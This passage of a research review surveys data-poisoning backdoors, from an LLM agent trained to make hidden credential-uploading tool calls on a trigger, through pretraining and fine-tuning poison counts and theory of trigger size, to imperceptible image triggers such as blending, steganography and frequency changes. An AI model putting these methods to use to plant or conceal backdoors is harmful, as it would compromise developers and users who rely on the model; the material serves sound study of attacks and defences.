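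Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned conversations matters, rather than their share of the training data. They overstate the case by adding that their runs show no steady trend when grouped by share. The backdoor installed in none of the runs with a poisoned share below 15%, in 46% of those between 25% and 35%, and in 85% of those between 55% and 65%. The rate dips once, to 35% in the group between 35% and 45%, but that group has only 17 runs, so the dip could easily be chance. An upward trend would appear even if only the number mattered, because runs with more poisoned conversations usually had a higher share of them too. A share of nearly one half did not help when there were fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, which is better evidence that the number matters.

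Using more than 750 poisoned conversations did not guarantee success. Four runs that differed only in their random seed, each with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign conversations, had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had installed the backdoor.

### When too much poison gives the backdoor away

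The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the agent showed the backdoor behavior only when the trigger was present. The table covers the 63 runs in which the backdoor was successfully installed.

| Benign conversations | Runs with an installed backdoor | Runs where it fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests | Median firing rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
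| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The agent learns from the poisoned conversations to issue the hidden command, and from the benign ones not to issue it when the trigger is absent. When there were at least as many benign conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when there were fewer.

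A high poisoning rate can expose a backdoor even if nobody notices anything odd about the poisoned examples, because the agent may upload credentials in response to nearly every request and so fail even a casual test. With only 795 benign conversations, the attacker has a narrow range of poisoned conversations to choose from, since the backdoor needs at least 750 to install and starts to fire indiscriminately when they outnumber the benign ones. A larger clean dataset widens that range. Additional clean data therefore mainly helped to keep the backdoor hidden here, whereas on the older view it protects the developer by diluting the poison.

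This limit matters for small fine-tuning datasets, but it would hardly affect an attacker who adds 250 poisoned documents to a pretraining corpus, which has many thousands of times more clean text than poisoned text.

### Ten examples or a thousand

In July 2026 Digital Trends reported a test that needed far fewer examples. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. She first got a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when instructed not to. She then moved on to security flaws, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

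*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, relays reporting by The Register. It does not name the model or give the amount of clean data or the success rate, so the result cannot be placed on a poisoning curve. It describes behaviours planted in this way as active only under specific conditions, but does not describe a trigger. Whether there was a trigger matters because a model that writes insecure code on every request has less to learn than one that must also recognise when to do it.

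The tests differ in several other ways:

| Test | Behaviour | Stage and model | Poisoned examples | Criterion for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining, 600M–13B parameters | More than 100, at most 250 | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 30–34, by the fitted formula | 80% success |
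| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 | More than 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden tool call | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | At least 750, often more than 1,000 | At least 90% success |
| Paxton-Fear, in Digital Trends | Insecure code | Fine-tuning, model not named | 10 | "Reliably" |

The behaviour being taught probably explains much of the gap. A model trained on a lot of code has already seen plenty of insecure code, and a model that refuses harmful requests can often still answer them. A few poisoned examples may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. By contrast, the agent in *SilentCall* had to learn one exact command, add it to a correct one, and distinguish 2026 from other years.

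Training settings could account for much of the rest, since the learning rate alone changed the requirement more than fourfold on GPT-3.5-turbo. The choice of examples could too, because Pallakonda and colleagues took theirs from a shuffled pool, whereas Muhamed and colleagues had searched for the most effective ones. The criterion for success also matters, especially for results near a threshold. One of the four runs with 2,000 poisoned conversations reached 88.6%, which counted as a failure in *SilentCall* but would have passed the 80% mark.

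Larger models may also be easier to compromise. Digital Trends reports that they were in Paxton-Fear's test, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier research with the same finding. Architecture seems to matter less. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used one fine-tuning method to plant a backdoor in five open-weight models with different architectures. The backdoor inserted malicious code only when the model was working on certain software projects, and it worked reliably in all five models.

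These tests differed in behaviour, model and training settings, so the effect of each cannot be separated. Their results still show that no single number of examples is a safe limit. A developer who watches for about 250 poisoned documents because of the pretraining result could still miss ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset.

### Larger models and later training

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Leading models are much larger and are trained on trillions of tokens. Qwen3-4B is smaller, so the runs with it do not extend the tested range. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a bigger corpus offers more places to plant the same few hundred documents. This follows if the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant beyond the sizes they tested, which is plausible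 but an extrapolation. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. The high threshold in *SilentCall* suggests that they do, though its training setup differed too much for a direct comparison.

A backdoor planted during pretraining must also survive whatever the developer does to the model afterwards. Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia model until its language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

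Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor more precise. Immediately after training on fully poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon corrected this, while the backdoor faded slowly. Poison that enters early in pretraining may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but less likely to be set off by a developer by accident.

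In fine-tuning, the order of the data mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor from Llama, and the attack's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 of them. When the poisoned examples came last, the attack worked well with at least 100 of them, but 20 were too few. Scattering them at random was the most effective arrangement overall, and it is also the one an outside contributor could most realistically expect.

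Backdoors are harder to preserve through safety training, which aims to remove unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues simulated this training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. However, these examples targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot choose examples so well.

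Souly and colleagues describe earlier studies as having mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted during pretraining mostly survived if they made the model produce gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors lasted longer in larger models, but they had planted theirs after pretraining.

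The 250-document result therefore applies to a model that has just finished pretraining, while users normally receive one that has had much more training. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the study among research showing that limited poisoning in pretraining can produce "persistent behaviors". Souly and colleagues make a narrower claim and state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic training after pretraining.

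## The theory of poisoning rate against trigger visibility

The experiments on language models varied the amount of poison but kept the trigger fixed. An attacker who can plant only a few poisoned examples might compensate with a larger trigger, which is easier for the model to learn but also easier for a person to notice. Several theoretical papers analyze this tradeoff in models simple enough to solve exactly.

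### Two classes and a poisoned cluster

Each input in these models is a point whose coordinates could be, for example, the pixel values of an image. The clean points form two equally large classes, labelled +1 and −1, in bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds around the centres μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same shape, wide in directions where the data vary a lot and narrow where they vary little. The attacker takes a share π of the +1 class, moves each of those points by αv and changes its label to −1. Here v is a direction of length 1 and α is the trigger magnitude. The training set then has three clusters:

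| Cluster | Share of training set | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class +1 | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean, class −1 | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

Since π is a share of one class, the poisoning rate for the whole training set is π/2. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to a +1 input and hopes that the model outputs −1.

The magnitude α is only a rough measure of visibility, because a change of the same magnitude looks different on four pixels than across the whole image.

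### What success depends on

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied a close variant in which the attacker poisons examples from both classes at a rate ρ. They proved limits on the poisoned model's error that depend on the poisoning rate, the magnitude and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. If we measure error as the absolute difference between the predicted and the true probability of a label, their upper limits are

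- error on clean inputs ≤ (R + h) / (1 − ρ)
- error on triggered inputs ≤ (R + h) / ρ

R is the model's ordinary error on data like its poisoned training set, and it usually shrinks as that set grows. The overlap h is the share of clean points that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class centre along the trigger's direction. A larger trigger reduces h because it moves the poisoned points to where there are few clean ones. The model can then treat the two groups differently without making mistakes on either.

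The second limit is divided by ρ, so it is weak when little of the data is poisoned. At a rate of 1%, it is 100 times R + h. With one poisoned example among a million, it is a million times R + h, which is too large to be useful. Wang and colleagues did not settle when an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero, but they suspected that the answer depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data.

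They call an attack successful if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs are at most a constant multiple of a clean model's error. With Gaussian data and a fixed poisoning rate, the trigger's magnitude α must then grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. This follows from the definition of success, because a clean model improves with more data and the overlap must shrink to match. Going from 10,000 examples to a million raises the required magnitude by only 22%, although the attacker must also supply 100 times as many poisoned examples to keep the rate fixed.

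Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger magnitude by putting a BadNets-style square patch on CIFAR-10 images. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, out of 255, increased backdoor accuracy from 87% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90% to 93%, as the first limit would suggest.

### The best direction for a trigger

For a trigger of a given magnitude, the best direction is the one in which the clean data thin out fastest. With Gaussian data, this is the direction of smallest variance. Moving a point by one unit takes it well outside a cloud of data that is a tenth of a unit wide in that direction, but usually leaves it inside a cloud that is ten units wide.

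In the extreme case, the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, as when a pixel is black in every training image. Wang and colleagues proved that a trigger in that direction succeeds at any magnitude above zero, which helps to explain how triggers too faint for people to see can work. However, this result applies as the dataset grows without limit, and it does not establish how much data a very faint trigger needs.

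Their simulation used two classes in two dimensions, with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the low-variance direction. That direction was also at right angles to the line between the class centres, so the simulation cannot separate the benefit of low variance from that of avoiding the direction that distinguishes the classes. Their tests on CIFAR-10 give some further support. Three triggers from the literature on hard-to-notice attacks changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to the spread of the data, than the BadNets patch did.

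Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, varied the direction more systematically. They calculated the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars, picked 20 that ranged from low to high variance, and used each as a trigger of the same magnitude. They trained a ResNet-18 25 times for each direction, and the attack worked best along the low-variance ones. They also proved that the direction of smallest variance is the best trigger for a linear model trained with squared loss, provided the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

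### The budget curve

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved the three-cluster model exactly to find the budget curve α(π). This curve gives the smallest trigger magnitude that reaches a chosen attack success rate when the attacker poisons a share π of the class. It depends on whether the model being trained can learn new features.

Suppose first that the model is linear, so it computes a score f(x) = w·x + c and outputs the label that matches the score's sign. Suppose also that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and measure α in standard deviations of the clean data along v. Without poison, a point's position along v does not help predict its label, so the model gives that direction no weight.

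The poisoned points change this, because they lie a distance α along v and all carry the label −1. When there is little poison, their pull on the weight is proportional to their number and to their distance, so the weight along v becomes roughly −k·πα, where k depends only on how well separated the classes are. A triggered test input has also moved by α along v. Its score therefore changes by the weight times the distance:

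−k·πα × α = −k·πα²

To keep this effect constant as π shrinks, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).

For a model that learns features, Seddik and Seddik add one quadratic term to the score:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)·(u·x)² + c

The feature u·x measures how far the input lies in a direction u, and the model can respond to the square of that distance. In their idealised case, training has already turned u towards the trigger. The squared distance is about α² for poisoned points and about 1 for clean ones, so training sets β to roughly −k·πα². A triggered test input also has a squared distance of about α², so the quadratic term changes its score by

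−(k/2)·πα² × α² = −(k/2)·πα⁴

In the feature-learning model, the trigger size α has to grow only in proportion to π^(−1/4), where π is the poisoning rate. If the poisoning rate falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be √100 = 10 times larger in the linear model but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times larger in the feature-learning model.

These expressions hold when the effect is small. With a larger trigger the response levels off, and Seddik and Seddik give the attack success rate in the limit of very little poison and a very large trigger:

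- linear model: Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πα²/(πα² + 2) )
- feature-learning model: Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πα⁴/(πα⁴ + 4) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. S is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either centre, in standard deviations, so that a clean model's accuracy is Φ(S). With S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93%, and the formulas give these trigger magnitudes for a 90% attack success rate:

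| Poisoned share of the class (π) | Linear model | Feature-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.001% | 793 | 33.5 |

The trigger's size is measured in standard deviations along its direction, so its visibility depends heavily on that direction. A change of ten standard deviations would be obvious in a pixel that varies a lot, but could be invisible in a direction where the images hardly vary. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers are easier to plant in high-variance directions, but their formula implies the opposite, because the required α is proportional to the standard deviation along v. The formula agrees with Wang and colleagues and with Flynn and colleagues.

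Both kinds of model have the same maximum success rate, about 98.5% in this example, because some clean points lie so deep inside their own class that no trigger flips them. Clean accuracy averaged over both classes changes only in proportion to π², and Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves almost nothing for a defender to detect. But their proof shows that accuracy on the attacked class falls in proportion to π while accuracy on the other class rises by the same amount. With S = 1.5 and π = 1%, each changes by about 0.3 percentage points, so a developer would need a large test set for each class to notice.

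### How well the curve fits

Seddik and Seddik checked their exponents on pairs of classes from three image datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from FashionMNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they calculated the class means and the pixel covariance, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those means and covariance. They varied π from 1% to 36% and searched for the smallest triggers that reached 60% and 90% success, respectively. On a logarithmic plot, the slopes were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the model with the quadratic term.

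This confirms the mathematics more than it shows that the theory holds for images, because the training points were synthetic and followed the distribution the theory assumes. Even the lowest poisoning rate tested was far above the rates that matter for web-scale data. The trigger also pointed in the direction of greatest variance, where the formula predicts that an attack is hardest.

At π = 1% and a trigger magnitude of 1 in pixel units, the success rates were far apart:

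| Dataset | Linear: clean accuracy | Linear: attack success | Quadratic: clean accuracy | Quadratic: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85% | 15% | 97% | 97% |
| FashionMNIST | 94% | 7% | 97% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 33% | 71% | 53% |

The linear model's attack success is about what its ordinary mistakes would produce. On CIFAR-10, for example, it misclassifies 34% of clean inputs. The theory predicts equal clean accuracy for the two models, but on MNIST they differ by 12 points. Some factor outside the theory therefore causes this difference, and it may also account for part of the gap in attack success.

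Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network once with its features almost frozen and once with them free to change. The network with free features needed a smaller trigger at every poisoning rate they tried, on all three image datasets and on synthetic data. The result supports the claim that feature learning makes backdoors easier to plant, but it doesn't establish the exponent of −1/4 for real networks.

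The assumption that training turns the feature towards the trigger seems safer. When Seddik and Seddik let training choose the direction u in a synthetic example, its alignment with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. Even weak alignment can be enough, because the law more favourable to the attacker applies once alignment exceeds about π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 10% at π = 0.01%. A fixed random feature would have almost no alignment with the trigger in a space with thousands of dimensions.

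### Whether the curve explains a constant poison count

Seddik and Seddik's result is a poor fit for the finding they present it as explaining, by Souly and colleagues, that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough however much clean text a model trains on. With a fixed number of poisoned documents, their theory still requires a larger trigger as the clean data grow. The clean data grew 20-fold between the smallest and largest of those pretraining runs, which lowers π by a factor of 20. The trigger must then be 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times larger under the feature-learning model, compared with 4.5 times under the linear model.

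Souly and colleagues did not enlarge their trigger as the clean text grew. With α fixed, both of Seddik and Seddik's formulas depend on π alone, so an attacker facing 20 times as much clean text must supply 20 times as many poisoned examples to keep the poisoned share constant. In the example with S = 1.5, a 20-fold dilution would cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 16% in both the linear and the feature-learning model. The smaller exponent therefore helps only an attacker who can enlarge the trigger.

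A more promising explanation starts from directions that the clean data do not use. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, took up Wang and colleagues' open question and proved that one poisoned example can plant a backdoor if its magnitude r is large enough. For a linear classifier, training minimises

½‖w‖² + K · (sum of the errors on all examples)

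where the first term discourages large weights and K sets the importance of the errors. In general, the required r grows with the number of clean examples, because each may push the weights against the poison. In an unused direction, none of them does. The poisoned example can then raise the weight in its direction to as much as K·r, which gives the example itself a score of K·r². It needs a score of 1 to count as fully learned, so any r above 1/√K is enough, however many clean examples there are.

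A phrase that never appears in ordinary text is roughly an unused direction, so this result fits a constant count of poisoned examples better than the budget curve does. But the result assumes that the developer adds up the errors. If the developer averages them and keeps the same penalty on large weights, K shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the required magnitude grows as √n, which matches the linear budget curve for one poisoned example among n. Language models are also much more complicated than linear classifiers, so the comparison only suggests why clean data might fail to dilute a rare trigger.

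Peinemann and colleagues extended their general result to multilayer networks and tested the attack on text, image and tabular datasets. A single poisoned example achieved 100% success at magnitudes far below those the proofs require. They did not study whether a developer would notice the example. An example that lies far outside the rest of the data is an obvious candidate for removal, so an attacker who needs only one may still have trouble getting it into the training set.

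### When a larger training trigger backfires

In all of the budget calculations, the trigger has the same magnitude in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues let the two magnitudes differ. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign is limited in how large the sticker can be, but can choose any magnitude for the trigger in the poisoned training images.

Flynn and colleagues studied linear classifiers with about as many input dimensions as training examples. If θ is the vector of learned weights, the trigger alignment h_v = v·θ is the amount by which a test trigger of magnitude 1 moves the score towards the attacker's label. For squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, they found

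h_v(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where α is the magnitude in training, and A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on it. The slope of this curve is A(B − Cα²)/(B + Cα²)², so the alignment rises until α = √(B/C) and then falls.

The alignment is low at first because a faint trigger hardly distinguishes the poisoned examples from clean ones. It falls again when the trigger is very large because the poisoned examples become too easy to fit. The trigger contributes α times the alignment to a poisoned example's score, so when α is large, a small weight is enough to produce the right label and training does not increase it further. A test trigger of ordinary size then has little effect. With logistic loss, which is common in classification, the alignment also shrinks towards zero, at a rate of at most about (log α)/α.

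The attack success rate depends on the alignment and on the test magnitude, α_test:

attack success rate = Φ( (α_test · h_v − h_μ) / σ )

Here h_μ measures how strongly the model responds to the real difference between the classes, and σ is the spread of its scores. Flynn and colleagues showed that h_μ rises with the training magnitude, because poisoned examples that are easy to separate interfere less with the main task. A higher h_μ improves clean accuracy but makes the backdoor harder to trigger. Attack success therefore also peaks at a finite training magnitude, though not necessarily at exactly √(B/C).

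To see whether deep networks behave the same way, Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars with a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger was a 2×2-pixel patch in the corner. They trained with 20 trigger magnitudes from 0 to 1.5 and always tested with a magnitude of 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 37 on the scale of 0 to 255. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success rose to a peak and then declined as the training magnitude increased, while clean accuracy increased. The theory covers only linear models, so this is evidence that the effect extends beyond them, but the experiment used only one pair of classes and one network.

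### Why the peak and the budget curve agree

The peak seems to contradict the budget curve, on which a larger trigger always helps. The difference lies in the test trigger. If it grows along with the training trigger, its effect on the score is

α · h_v(α) = Aα² / (B + Cα²)

which rises steadily towards A/C. An example with A = 1, B = 4 and C = 1 puts the peak at α = 2:

| Training magnitude α | Effect of a test trigger of magnitude 1 | Effect of a test trigger of magnitude α |
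|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The last column follows the same kind of curve as the fraction πα²/(πα² + 2) in Seddik and Seddik's formula for linear models. As α grows, the model puts less weight on the trigger direction, but the test trigger grows faster than that weight shrinks.

Flynn and colleagues' formula also shows that an attacker who cannot enlarge the test trigger cannot make up for a lack of poison by enlarging the training trigger. When there is little poison, A and C are proportional to the poisoning rate and B does not depend on it. Cutting the poison by a factor of 100 therefore moves the peak to a training magnitude 10 times larger and reduces its height, A/(2√(BC)), by a factor of 10. Even with the best training magnitude, the test trigger must then be 10 times larger to have the same effect, exactly as on the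 linear budget curve. Far beyond the peak, adding more poison at the same magnitude reduces the alignment, because the model can fit the poison with even less weight.

Seddik and Seddik's feature-learning model also produces a peak if the test trigger stays fixed. When there is little poison, their solution for β is proportional to πα²/(1 + πα⁴/4), which is largest at α = (4/π)^(1/4) and then declines. Feature learning lowers the magnitude at which the peak occurs, but an attacker can still exceed it.

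## Triggers that people do not notice

Trigger magnitude measures how far a trigger moves an input, but people can miss a large change to an image and notice a small one. Researchers therefore use other measures of whether a trigger is imperceptible. Some compare pixel values, and others are designed to approximate human vision. In a few studies, researchers ask people to find the poisoned images.

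### Distances and similarity scores

Let δ be the list of changes that a trigger makes to an image's colour values, which run from 0 to 255. An attacker can limit δ in several ways:

- the number of pixels changed
- the l2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), which combines all the changes
- the l∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single value

The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Many papers also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *3S-Attack* (2025) defines as

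PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible value, here 255, and MSE is the average of the squared changes δᵢ². PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the two images are closer.

The table applies these measures to two changes to a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels.

| Change | Pixels changed | l2 | l∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 442 | 255 | 30.1 |
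| Every colour value raised by 8 | 1,024 | 443 | 8 | 30.1 |

Most people would notice a white dot added to a black background but miss a slight brightening spread over many pixels. The l2 norm and the PSNR are almost the same for both changes, and the count of changed pixels is far higher for the brightening. Of these measures, only the l∞ norm correctly ranks the dot as more noticeable.

The l∞ norm can also be misleading. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) compared a white square at 10% opacity with their own hidden patterns. The square should have been much harder to see, with an l∞ of 23 against 83 for their patterns and a PSNR of 46 against 27. But they judged it "quite obvious", especially on dark backgrounds, and thought their own images looked natural. Although they were judging their own method, the example shows that these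 measures can differ greatly from what a person sees.

These measures do not depend on how the changes are arranged. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) criticises MSE for not considering neighbouring pixels, yet recommends PSNR where human perception matters. PSNR is MSE on a logarithmic scale, so it has the same fault.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images x and y:

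SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is an image's mean, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two images, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Identical images score 1. Another score, LPIPS, runs both images through a neural network pretrained on images and adds up the squared differences between their internal features (*I2I Backdoor*, 2024), so identical images score 0.

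Neither score has an agreed threshold. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats LPIPS values of up to 0.29 as imperceptible, but reports values below 0.11 for BadNets, whose patch is plainly visible. The score is low because it is averaged over the whole image, and a small patch leaves most of the image intact. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes BadNets as having high LPIPS scores. Both descriptions could be right, since "high" depends on the patch and on which other attacks it is compared with.

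### Single pixels and blended patterns

The trigger that changes the fewest pixels, one in 784, is the bright pixel that Gu and colleagues put in the corner of MNIST digits. Only its small size hides it, because the corner is always dark and the contrast is nearly as large as possible. Resizing or compressing the image could blur it away. Poisoning the training data alone can plant this backdoor, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results on trigger size suggest that a single pixel requires more poisoned data than a larger trigger would.

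Blending spreads the trigger over the whole image instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern k into a photograph x at opacity λ:

x^b = λ·k + (1 − λ)·x

"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" describes an attack on a face-recognition model trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. It assumes that the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data. The attacker only adds photographs blended with a pattern, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, and labels them with a chosen person's name.

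The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, which a reviewer is less likely to notice, and a more opaque one at test time, which is more likely to activate the backdoor. The table shows attack success rates for the random pattern.

| Training opacity | Poisoned images | Test opacity 10% | Test opacity 20% | Test opacity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
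| 10% | 230 | 8.7% | 53.8% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 1,154 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 230 | 5.1% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

Attacks with 115 poisoned images, about 0.02% of the training set, succeeded 97% of the time, but only when the test trigger was easy to see. With the cartoon as the trigger, 115 images at a training opacity of just 2% gave 83% success at a test opacity of 20%. Chen and colleagues could clearly see the cartoon at 20% opacity, while the random pattern was still hard to make out.

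They then applied the same idea to something a person could wear, blending glasses into the training photographs at 20% opacity and testing the model with the glasses fully opaque. With medium or large purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after 57 poisoned images. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number of images gave a 7% success rate, probably because thin frames cover much less of the face.

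Results were less consistent in tests with real glasses and five volunteers. For each volunteer, the training data included 20 camera photographs of the other four wearing the glasses, as well as digitally edited images. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for every photograph of two volunteers to trigger the backdoor, but for the other three the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200.

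### Reflections

A trigger can also be visible but look innocent. In Liu, Ma and colleagues' *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), the trigger looks like a reflection in a window between the camera and the subject. The poisoned image is

x^b = x + x_R ⊗ k

where x_R is an unrelated photograph and the operation ⊗ k fades, blurs or doubles it. Fading imitates a reflection that is as sharp as the subject, and blurring one that is out of focus. Doubling imitates thick glass, which reflects an object twice.

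Some photographs work better than others as reflection triggers. Liu and colleagues started with 5,000 candidates and trained a model on images with reflections of 200 of them added. For each reflection, they counted how many validation images it caused the model to assign to the target class. They kept the 200 best and repeated the process. They did this on one traffic-sign dataset, then used the chosen photographs to attack other datasets too.

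The attacker needs access only to the training data, and adds reflections to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels remain correct. With 0.57% to 3.27% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 75% to 92% of the time on five datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 percentage points.

### Hidden patterns that differ from image to image

Steganography means hiding a message inside something else. A simple method writes the message into the last binary digit of each colour value, which changes the value by at most 1. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) hid triggers this way and found that larger triggers were easier to plant, so the attacker had to accept a more visible trigger to make the attack more successful.

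Li and colleagues used a neural network to hide the message, a short text such as the name of the target class, as faint noise in an image. They trained this encoder together with a decoder that reads the text back, so the encoder learned to keep the text readable while changing the image's appearance as little as possible. The noise depends on the image, so no two poisoned images contain exactly the same pattern.

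The attacker then discards the decoder, adds the encoded images to the training data under the target label, and uses the encoder again at test time. The attacker does not need to control training. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 classes of ImageNet and 100% of the time on a face dataset. With 2% poisoned, or 2,000 of the 100,000 ImageNet images, it still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

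Li and colleagues also took the noise made for one image and added it to another. This triggered the backdoor only 23% of the time on ImageNet, so the model had mostly not learned one fixed pattern. On faces it worked 98% of the time, perhaps because faces are so alike that the noise made for them is also similar.

### Changes in frequency

An image can be described as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up its broad areas of colour, and high-frequency waves its edges and fine texture. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, placed the trigger in these waves in an attack called FTrojan:

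1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour than in brightness.
2. Divide the colour channels into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which gives the size of each wave in a block.
3. Add a fixed amount, usually 30 or 50, to one middle-frequency wave and one high-frequency wave.
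4. Reverse the transform and convert the image back.

Each wave covers the whole block, so each pixel changes very little. With the usual scaling of the transform, adding 30 to a wave's coefficient changes a value in the colour channel by at most 30 × 2/32, or about 1.9.

FTrojan also works by poisoning data alone. With 5% of the training set poisoned, it succeeded 98.8% of the time on average across five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 0.56 points. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 50 images (0.1%) was enough for a high success rate. In a comparison on that dataset with 5% poisoned, FTrojan changed the images least, as measured by PSNR, and succeeded most often. Its PSNR was 40.9 and its success rate 99.97%, compared with 23.8 and 94.8% for BadNets and 17.3 and 73.2% for reflection triggers.

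On CIFAR-10, a trigger at one low frequency succeeded only 14% of the time, while one at a high frequency succeeded 99.9% of the time. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that low frequencies dominate natural images. A low-frequency trigger therefore has to stand out from the image's own content, whereas a high-frequency trigger lies where clean images hardly vary and where, in theory, a small trigger works best.

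Images usually have little high-frequency content, so a trigger placed there can stand out. Zeng and colleagues found strong high-frequency traces in images poisoned by a range of earlier attacks, including ones designed to be invisible, and defenders can use filters to look for these traces. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) objects that FTrojan leaves such traces too.

### Warping, and who controls the training

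In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. They choose random shifts for a 4 × 4 grid of points, scale them down, and interpolate smoothly between them to get a shift for every pixel. They apply the same warp to every poisoned image. With 10% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded at least about 99% of the time on four datasets.

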